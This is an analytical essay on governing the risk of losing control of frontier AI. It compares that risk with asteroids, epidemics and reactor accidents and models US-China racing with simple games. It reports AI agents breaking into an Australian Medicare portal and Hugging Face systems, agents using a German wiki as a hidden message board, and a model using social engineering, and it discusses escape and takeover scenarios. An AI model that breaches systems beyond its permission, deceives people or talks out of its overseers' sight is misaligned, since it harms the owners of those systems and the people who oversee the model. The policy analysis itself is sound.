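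Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences. In return, it would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. Negotiators disagree about how to enforce the second half of this exchange. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which company had used their data, or make it share the results.

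The September 2026 round did not settle the matter. Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and what a state must do when it detects one (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November the members again promised to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

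The United States will have no vote there. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The regulations are open to states outside the organization, so leaving it need not end the duty to notify, but the WHO lost its largest funder. In his order, Trump complained about how the WHO had handled a pandemic that began in China, about political influence over the organization, and about American dues much larger than China's. These complaints bear on AI because they show that rivalry between the two countries affected the WHO, even though a virus is about as clear a common threat as states can face.

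Rival states have sometimes cooperated against a shared danger. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, the United States later contributed money and experts, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign required little trust between the superpowers because both wanted the disease gone and each could see for itself whether people were still catching it.

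### Reactor accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The rest of the world found out two days later, when instruments at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactivity that had not come from the station. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. This is very fast for a treaty. It helped that a state can join without changing anything about its reactors.

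Under the nuclear notification convention, a government must report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and other data that help to assess it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the treaty, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, this information goes to the affected states, directly or through the agency, and to the agency itself. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. A companion convention, adopted the same day, sets out how a state can ask others for help. The Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow on accidents had no such provision. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's entry on the notification convention lists 136 parties, including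 a few international organizations.

The convention's duty to report accidents covers any reactor, wherever it is, including those on military submarines, but it does not cover nuclear warheads. A separate article says that states "may" report other nuclear accidents. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, declared that they would also report accidents with weapons, but these are statements of policy, which the states can change.

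Exempting warheads was a sensible compromise in 1986, because reactors and warheads are different objects, usually in different places, and negotiators could write a list that separated them. Negotiators could not write such a list for frontier AI, because the same models serve civilian and military users. If governments copied the exemption, any of them could avoid reporting an accident by calling the model military. If they left it out, the armed forces would probably oppose the treaty. A rule based on where the harm occurs might work better than one based on the model's purpose. The 1986 convention already relies partly on such a test, since the duty to report depends on whether a release could matter to another state.

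In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident, and Russia denied that one had happened. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia might not have been obliged to notify them even if the scientists were right. Even without a report, the rest of Europe knew that something had happened, because radioactive material drifts across borders and air filters catch it. Foreign governments might get no such sign of an escaped AI model until it did something conspicuous on a network they were watching.

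### Which case misalignment resembles

The table compares the three dangers with the loss of control of frontier AI.

| Danger | Do people cause it? | Who gains from the risky conduct? | Who can cause it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | No, unless someone misuses deflection | Nobody, since there is no risky conduct | Nobody | One advanced space power, given years of warning |
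| Epidemic | Partly, through farming, wildlife trade, travel and laboratory work | Traders, farmers and researchers, usually modestly | Almost any state, mostly without choosing to | At first the state where it starts, later only many states together |
| Reactor accident | Yes, through design, operation and upkeep | The operator and its customers, who get electricity | About thirty states with nuclear power, and others with research reactors | The operator and its government, with help from abroad |
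| Loss of control of frontier AI | Yes, through training, testing and release | The developer and its state, perhaps enormously | A few companies in a few states for now | The developer before an escape; afterwards data-centre owners in many states, and possibly nobody |

Asteroids are the weakest analogy for AI, although they are the favourite example of a threat that ought to unite humanity. Most of the difficulty of governing AI comes from the gains to be made from risky conduct, and nobody profits from an asteroid. No company would have to give up sales to make the asteroid 2024 YR4 less dangerous, and no government had to wonder whether its rival was secretly letting it come closer. The remaining problems are tracking asteroids and paying for a rocket to deflect them. The asteroid institutions are still worth copying in one respect. Their members set the thresholds for a warning years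 before they needed them, so nobody had to argue about the politics of a warning while the estimated probability of impact was rising.

Epidemics are a closer parallel to loss of control of AI, particularly once a model has escaped. A virus copies itself and crosses borders, and a state that clears it out can catch it again from a neighbour. The same could be true of a model that copies itself to rented machines. But outbreaks often begin without anyone knowingly taking a large risk, and a government can fight them without giving up an industry it is counting on for its future.

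Of the three, reactor accidents are the most similar to loss of control of AI, because the operator keeps most of the benefit while its neighbours share the risk, as with frontier AI. The operator can also reduce that risk at its own expense, by building better containment or shutting down for repairs. Reactor regulation developed nationally first, then internationally. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to safety improvements inside the United States before it contributed to international standards. AI rules could well develop in the same order, although there may be less time.

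The analogy between AI and nuclear reactors is weak on competition. When a utility closes a reactor for six months, it loses money, but its country does not fall behind a rival militarily. A frontier AI developer may lose its lead if it pauses for that long, and its government may care about that more than the developer does. Nobody understands misalignment as well as engineers understand reactor meltdowns, which also makes it harder to write down what a careful AI developer would do.

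### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues, a group of sixteen that includes researchers from Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai, think the idea of a global public good partly helps with AI, because a company pays the whole cost of making its models safe but gets only part of the benefit. It will therefore tend to do too little, and so will a state. They also describe three difficulties.

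If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. This is a drawback of comparing AI with asteroids, for which no one is responsible. It is less of a drawback with reactors, because the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires the state where the accident happened to report it.

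Safety and capability also overlap, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". States can share some safety work without making anybody's models more powerful. Their examples include shutdown mechanisms, testing protocols and incident response plans. Alignment research is harder to separate from capability because it can also make a system more reliable and useful, so a state that shares its results may improve a rival's models. Sagan and Ostro's worry applies more strongly here, because the best reply to them was that a redirected asteroid makes a poor weapon, while a model that does exactly what its owner wants is valuable for nearly every purpose, including military ones.

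Fairness to poorer countries remains a difficulty, because they may see safety rules as a way of keeping them from AI's benefits. In negotiations over the pathogen annex, countries that were expected to supply warning of outbreaks asked what they would get in return, and the question has held up a finished treaty for more than a year. A country that agreed to let foreign experts trace an escaped model through its data centres might reasonably ask for access to advanced models in exchange.

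"AI safety" covers too many activities to fit one of Barrett's types. Knowledge of how to align a model looks like a single best effort. If one laboratory finds a method that works and publishes it, every other developer can use it without leaving less for anyone else. A rich state might pay for the research on its own to protect itself. But the laboratory may keep the method secret, so that others benefit little, or it may publish a method that competitors decline to use because it slows training or weakens the model.

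Prevention depends on what all the developers do, and especially on the worst of them. Suppose ten developers each build frontier models. Nine of them run a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of one, the tenth runs a 20% chance, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them loses control during the year is

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.8) ≈ 20.7%.

Total risk falls only to about 20.4% if the nine careful developers each halve their risk, but to about 10.8% if the careless one does. The figures are invented, and this is not a pure weakest-link case, because every developer's care affects the total. But it is close enough to show why a careful state should worry about a careless one, and why it might even benefit from making that developer safer.

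How much such help can achieve depends on why the tenth developer is careless. If it lacks skilled people or good tests, it resembles a country with a weak vaccination programme, and the others can send experts and tools. Blomquist and colleagues propose something similar when they apply the weakest-link idea to AI and recommend basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever people develop or deploy it. They also apply the best-efforts idea, and they treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, partly because developers might otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest.

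They do not apply Barrett's category of mutual restraint, but they describe the problem behind it. They write that states may be reluctant to spend heavily on safety if they fear that rivals are putting the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. The tenth developer may know how to test its model for another three months, yet may release it now because a competitor is about to release one. Sending it experts would not solve this. To delay, it would have to believe that the competitor would wait too, and its government would have to believe the same of the competitor's government. The health regulations and the nuclear accident convention contain nothing to create that trust, because they deal mainly with what a state must do once something has started to go wrong. Arms control negotiators have much more experience with promises of mutual restraint, although they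 gained it with weapons that states meant to be dangerous.

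## Would loss of control threaten every state?

Anyone who wants governments to treat loss of control as they treat epidemics and reactor accidents has to defend four claims:

1. A system out of control would harm states regardless of where its developer built it.
2. No state could aim it or profit from it.
3. No state could protect itself alone.
4. Governments believe all of this.

If all four claims were true, Washington and Beijing would have about as little to bargain over as they had with the asteroid 2024 YR4. The claim about governments' beliefs concerns politics rather than the danger itself, but it matters just as much in practice, because officials who do not see a shared danger will not negotiate as if they faced one.

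### Harm across borders

In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent researching public spending on medicines. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government institute. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

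No patient is known to have been harmed. The portal provides aggregate figures to researchers, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still took the portal offline, began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce.

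OpenAI learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organizations around the world of security incidents involving misaligned agents.

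The best-known of these incidents happened in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the models got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model and says the models' actions were misaligned with the tasks it had set them.

OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who investigated it inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in writing to OpenAI that the agents had communicated there for weeks and that there were signs of more misused websites.

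Both OpenAI and Anthropic had such problems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had disclosed an incident of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found one of Anthropic's models using social engineering, which means deceiving people, usually to get access or information.

These incidents support the claim that harm can cross borders. Neither Australia nor Germany built the models involved. The agent entered an Australian system because the figures it was searching for were there, and a question about medicine prices in China could have led it to a ministry in Beijing. Australian ministers could call the intrusion minor partly because Australia is an American ally, and Chinese ministers might have viewed a similar intrusion differently.

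The incidents are weaker evidence that every state is in danger. A country that keeps few records online has less for an agent to break into, and would probably be harmed only by a much larger accident.

### From small incidents to a catastrophe

All of these incidents would count as "deviations", the mildest band in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025). A deviation becomes a "bounded" loss of control roughly when it does enough economic damage for American agencies to treat it as a national-level event, and a breached statistics portal falls far short of that threshold.

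According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity.

The 2026 incidents are good evidence about opportunity, because people repeatedly provided it by mistake. OpenAI says that in some outside tests of its models, a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the public internet. The incidents are also some evidence about propensity, since agents got past barriers without being told to. But breaking into a portal to find a statistic is very different from working to stay out of human control.

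The incidents are least informative about capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and that models had copied themselves to new machines only in laboratory settings. The exchanges on the German wiki went on long enough that some of this may already be out of date. Still, none of the agents in these incidents is known to have kept running after its developer tried to stop it.

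Much of the evidence also comes from the company responsible. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune reported that the company set the terms and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs. Suppose that a company has made 3 billion runs without a catastrophe, and that each run has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is

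(1 − *p*)³ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰,

or about 5% if *p* is one in a billion. With 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only values of *p* above one in a billion. But if *p* were exactly one in a billion, the next 3 billion runs would cause a catastrophe with a probability of about 95%. The same record is also what one would expect if *p* were zero. Real runs are not all alike, and newer models are more capable, so past runs are an even poorer guide than this. Apollo Research makes a similar point, arguing that assurance has to come in advance and cannot simply rest on the absence of incidents.

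Some researchers think a catastrophic loss of control is implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their arguments that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Other experts think even human extinction is plausible. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. It concludes that there is not enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities will lead to a loss of control.

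The 2026 incidents arguably do not prove the doubters wrong. The models were running in tests, often with reduced safeguards, and the damage was slight. The Medicare agent was looking for health statistics and showed no sign of seeking power.

Their argument about monitoring has been weakened more. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach, and the Australian agency did not find it at all. Monitoring can improve, though. OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would watch new models more closely during training, and Information Age reported that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents.

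These doubts should affect some kinds of diplomacy more than others. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may still want a phone call when a foreign AI agent breaks into its health service, but it will be much less willing to slow its own developers.

### Who could aim it, and who could gain

The claim that no state could aim or profit from loss of control depends on how much control people have lost.

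In a total loss of control, copies of an AI system run in data centres on several continents, and nobody, including the developer, can direct or remove them, so no government can aim the system at another state. The developer's country is in as much danger as any other, and perhaps more if most of the copies are there.

Someone might still release such a system on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions malice as a possible motive, along with the belief that reducing human control over AI would be good. A government facing defeat in a war might also threaten to release one. But carrying out the threat would endanger that government too, so the claim that loss of control threatens every state holds up well in this case.

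Loss of control is less clearly a threat to every state when the accident is confined to one country. Gruetzemacher describes many AI agents competing for resources so fast that they exhaust a country's energy or available cash before anyone can step in. Suppose this happens to the banks in state A, while its rival, state B, uses different software and has little money there. B did not cause the crisis, but it may gain as investors move their money out of A and A's government is distracted. B may also lose if it sells a lot to A. If B's experts work out what set the agents off, B could later trigger the same kind of crisis deliberately, as a weapon.

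The claim that loss of control would threaten every state fails for a partly misaligned system that still serves its owner. The Medicare agent, for example, got OpenAI some of the figures it wanted on medicine spending, but broke into a government portal to do so, which OpenAI did not want. If an intelligence service had an agent that usually followed instructions and occasionally went too far, the service might decide that the results were worth the trouble, especially as it could blame the excesses on a malfunction. It could also direct the agent, at least roughly, by choosing its tasks. In Sydney, Kwon said that other people might intentionally use agents to do what OpenAI's had done by accident.

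Partly misaligned systems will probably cause most of the AI incidents that reach diplomats in the next few years. They could also lead to something worse, because an owner who profits from such a system has a reason to keep using it and to give it more access. Apollo Research describes how developers and their customers could bring about a "state of vulnerability" by underestimating the risk or putting short-term gains first. A single malfunction could then cause a bounded or even a strict loss of control. States could therefore reach a disaster that benefits nobody, even though someone gained from each decision along the way.

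### What a state can do alone

A state can do much to protect itself. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Other proposals include hardware that makes autonomous systems obtain cryptographic authorization, and physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy supplies. Stocks of food and medicine would also help, because officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they think the population can survive it.

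None of this needs a treaty. Much of it would also help against human hackers, so a government can pay for it without first deciding whether AI is a shared hazard or an adversarial threat. Moving the data in Australia's ageing Medicare portal to a better-protected platform would have been even simpler and might have helped. The responsible minister asked officials to do this after the breach. Kwon's suggestion that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites was sound.

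But Australia found out about the breach only because a foreign company told it. The company's message went to a public inbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. National defences work poorly against an intrusion that nobody in the country has noticed, although this one did little harm in the meantime.

Removing a system that has spread abroad would be much harder. Gruetzemacher writes that an advanced system would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate worldwide. With only some of these, it might survive in a single region and return from there, as a virus can. A state could cut its foreign network connections, but it might have to keep them cut for as long as the system survived elsewhere. In the worst cases, governments might have to shut down power as well as networks, and Gruetzemacher warns that the loss of power could directly affect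 life support equipment for billions of people.

A government that cannot get the other state's help might intrude, as in the earlier example of the escaped model. Whether it could do so without serious consequences depends on where the servers are. The United States might manage it in a small country, but disabling servers in China would be far more dangerous, and Australia could hardly do it anywhere.

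How well a state can protect itself therefore depends on both the accident and the state. The United States and China, unlike Australia, can regulate the leading developers on their own soil. This would reduce the risk at its source, but each would still depend on how well the other regulated its own developers.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared what Chinese and American governments and companies had written about AI. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed. Two of the researchers then rated how far the two countries agreed on each topic. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed,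 "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different views.

On risks, Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between China and the United States about unreliable systems and about users knowing too little of how a system works. Overlap was weak only on privacy. It was moderate on "dangerous capabilities", but this category combined several very different risks. The two sides were fairly close on AI that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The study found some Chinese concern about AI systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of them in the United States.

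They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country said to its own people. This was sensible, since a government can sign a declaration abroad and ignore it at home. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, and their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024.

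The study has some weaknesses. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, against three of the American ones. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently they had marked the passages. More seriously, the American side relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the new administration avoided the word "safety", quoting Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". They also expected some continuity under Trump, including export controls on chips and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

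China became more explicit about loss of control in September 2025, when the committee that writes many of its AI standards and the national computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The committee thought AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, with the risk of its "vying with humanity for control" (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state-run China Daily). Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law and cybersecurity scholar, said the framework was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

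The framework is not binding, but its first version quickly led to formal standards, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Sheehan and Singer think it is written mainly for Chinese officials and companies, which makes it better evidence of what Beijing thinks than a speech at the United Nations would be. To guard against loss of control, the framework recommends that people keep the final decision and that developers install circuit-breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. But loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the document, and China's binding rules on AI have so far dealt mostly with politically sensitive content.

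The term "loss of control" can mislead anyone who compares the documents. The Chinese framework also uses it for terrorists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a form of misuse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese it can mean either that something does not work as intended or that people can no longer manage it. Sheehan and Singer add that, for Beijing, AI escaping human control would also mean AI escaping the Communist Party's control. An American official and a Chinese one could therefore agree that loss of control is dangerous while worrying about different things.

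Both countries have officially acknowledged the danger. The framework's references to humanity suggest that its drafters expect the harm to cross borders, and they also call for countries to share information about new AI threats. But it is much less clear whether either government believes that nobody could gain. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern in the American documents that investment could help rival countries use AI to strengthen their cyber capabilities. Both governments seem to expect that the kind of system that might one day escape control will first make its owner richer and stronger.

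### An accident that competition makes more likely

Misalignment is therefore best described as a possible transboundary accident arising from competition. It would be an accident because, in the typical case, no state wants it, and a small one has already crossed a border in the Australian breach. A catastrophic accident remains only a possibility, and serious researchers doubt it will ever happen.

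Competition affects how much care people take with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage influence where people deploy AI. Those who deploy it may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

Loss of control would be a shared danger like an asteroid only if there were also no way to profit from a partly misaligned system. If an agent that exceeded its instructions were useless to its owner, developers would fix the problem for their own sake, and governments would have little to negotiate beyond how to warn and help each other.

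Loss of control would be a purely adversarial threat only if a state could turn even a total loss of control against a rival. The state would need to direct the damage, or protect itself so well that it could release the system and let everyone else suffer. Neither seems possible today. But a state that made itself much safer than its rivals would have less to fear from an accident abroad, so national defences could weaken the common interest in preventing loss of control if only a few states had them.

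## What each state gains by restraint or by racing

Two governments can both fear losing control of frontier AI and still race to build it. Each has to weigh the advantage of being ahead against a danger that its own caution only partly reduces, because the other state's developers may cause the accident anyway. A simple hypothetical game shows which quantities determine whether a state gains more by restraint or by racing.

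### A game for two states

Suppose states A and B each choose once whether to race or show restraint, without seeing the other's choice. A state that races has its developers train and release models as fast as they can. A state that shows restraint makes its developers wait until it is satisfied that people can control the models.

If both states hold back, each gets 0. If only one races and there is no accident, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race and there is no accident, neither gets ahead, so each gets 0. If there is an accident, each state loses 100 instead, wherever the accident starts. These numbers are illustrative. They assume that an accident would be ten times as bad as losing the race, which some governments might dispute.

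If *p* is the probability of an accident with one racer and *q* the probability with two, the expected payoffs are:

- 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for a state that races alone
- −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for its restrained rival
- −100*q* for each of two racers

The table gives the results for three pairs of accident risks.

| Accident risk with one racer / two racers | Lone racer gets | Its restrained rival gets | Each of two racers gets | Each gets if both restrain |
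|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | 0 |
| 20% / 25% | −12 | −28 | −25 | 0 |
| 20% / 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | 0 |

At 5% and 8%, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A gets −8 by racing and −14.5 by restraining. The same is true of B, so both race and each gets −8, although each would have got 0 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to restrain is worth little, because each state gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps its own.

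At 20% and 25%, racing alone is a bad idea because it yields −12. But a state whose rival is racing anyway does slightly better by racing too, with −25 instead of −28. Each state will therefore do what it expects the other to do. This is a coordination problem, which the states can solve with enough trust. On these numbers they need surprisingly little, because A should hold back as long as it thinks B is more than 20% likely to do the same. At 10% and 15%, which also give a coordination problem, A would have to be more than 80% sure that B would hold back.

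If the risk of losing control of AI is 20% when one state races and 30% when both do, a state should restrain itself even if its rival is racing, because its payoff is −28 if it stays out and −30 if it joins. Neither state therefore needs a treaty or a promise to hold back.

A state with a restrained rival gains by racing only if the accident risk, *p*, is below 1/11, or about 9%. That limit rises with the prize. If the winner gained 50 and the loser lost 50, a state would race against a restrained rival at any accident risk below a third. Governments that expect AI to transform the economy and warfare may therefore accept risks that they would reject for a less important technology.

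The two states may also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose A's experts put it at 5% with one state racing and 8% with two, while B's experts put it at 20% and 25%, and each government knows what the other believes. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows A won't, so it races too, despite believing that the race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe.

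A joint declaration that loss of control is dangerous would not help, because both governments could sign it sincerely. B would have to convince A that even a lone racer runs a risk above 9%. This is difficult because B benefits if A holds back, which gives A reason to suspect B of exaggerating.

The difficulty disappears if there is no prize, so that a lone racer gains nothing and its rival loses nothing. Restraint is then better for each state at any accident risk, provided that a second racer adds to the danger. The asteroid case is like this because no state gains by making an impact more likely, although the two states may still disagree about how to share the cost of telescopes.

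### When safer technology does not make a race safer

Suppose the risk of an accident is 20% if one state races and 30% if both do, which is high enough that both hold back and there is no accident. Researchers then cut those risks to 5% and 8%. Both states race, and the chance of an accident rises from zero to 8%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find this effect in a richer model and call it risk compensation. In the model, two states gradually learn about a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough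 masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival wins first.

Each state scores −1 in a disaster, 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses. Enmity, *e*, is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the closer a state comes to regarding a loss as no better than a disaster. In the game between A and B, *e* is about 0.18.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between roughly 17% and 20%, the state behind may find deployment too dangerous and wait. Above 20%, the leader may wait as well, and if the state behind catches up, both use only the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more likely to end in disaster. Further cuts below 16% help, because the states are already taking the largest risks they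 can.

These figures describe the best case. Where several outcomes are consistent with self-interest, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, which real governments might fail to reach.

Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model, but it does make safety research less likely to backfire. Bitter rivals would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so giving them a safer one reduces the risk. This is an argument for the United States and China to share safety research. Between milder rivals, the model suggests that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they have one large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking it encourages.

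In the model, a close race can also be less dangerous than one in which a state lags behind. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, but one that has some chance of winning with inferior technology, and badly wants to avoid losing, will cut corners on safety. This may push the leader to deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the total risk falls.

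If this is right, American export controls on chips could raise the shared risk by keeping China slightly behind, or lower it by keeping China far behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing such general lessons about widening or narrowing the gap, and think that reducing enmity may work better. That seems wise, since nobody can measure how far behind China would have to be for the risk to fall. The disasters they consider also include accidental war and stolen weapons. Their basic model assumes that a state which keeps learning will eventually make the technology perfectly safe, but nobody can promise that learning will eliminate the risk of misalignment. They drop this assumption in an extension and get largely similar results.

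### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They start from what a supporter of racing has to believe and work out what else follows from it, without taking a position on how likely loss of control is.

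The supporter must believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which means overcoming even a rival's nuclear deterrent. They must also believe that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these beliefs:

- **War.** A rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack it while it still can, which is the same reasoning that leads others to propose sabotage as a deterrent.
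- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if it escaped. An escape would also be more likely, because the advantage is decisive only if the system improves faster than rivals can react, and such a jump leaves little time to develop controls.
- **Concentrated power.** If the state does keep control, the few people who run the system gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could then destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

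Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a coordination problem like the one A and B face at 20% and 25%. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible.

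In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The dangers of war and domestic tyranny make racing less attractive and so reduce the confidence required. But a government that considered foreign dominance as bad as human extinction would want much better verification than a one-in-nine chance implies.

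The argument also relies on "defensive realism", the theory that states mainly want to be secure and do not seek dominance for its own sake. In the game between A and B, with accident risks of 5% and 8%, suppose that a lone racer cares only about security and so gains nothing from winning, while its rival still loses 10. Racing alone now has a payoff of −5, so each state will restrain itself if it trusts the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, although the technology is no more dangerous. Some leaders plainly want more than security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

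Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they are less sure that a rival would attack. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. A government might still take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They point out that complacency makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments underestimate the risk of an AI system escaping control.

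They also report doubts about the decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Katzke and Futerman could reply that without a decisive advantage there is no case for racing to superintelligence. This is a good reply to supporters of a new Manhattan Project, but it does not address the more ordinary competition for customers, investment and better military software, in which a lead is valuable without being decisive. Katzke and Futerman say Washington mostly wants a general technological lead, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. But OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026 without any state project to build superintelligence.

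Rendall and colleagues' most useful point may be that racing is a choice. In a coordination problem, a state that announces a race gives its rival a reason to race too. They judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are wrong about China, the United States could end up holding back alone.

### What people do in experiments

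Economists and biologists have tested similar problems with students and real money, mostly with climate change in mind. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

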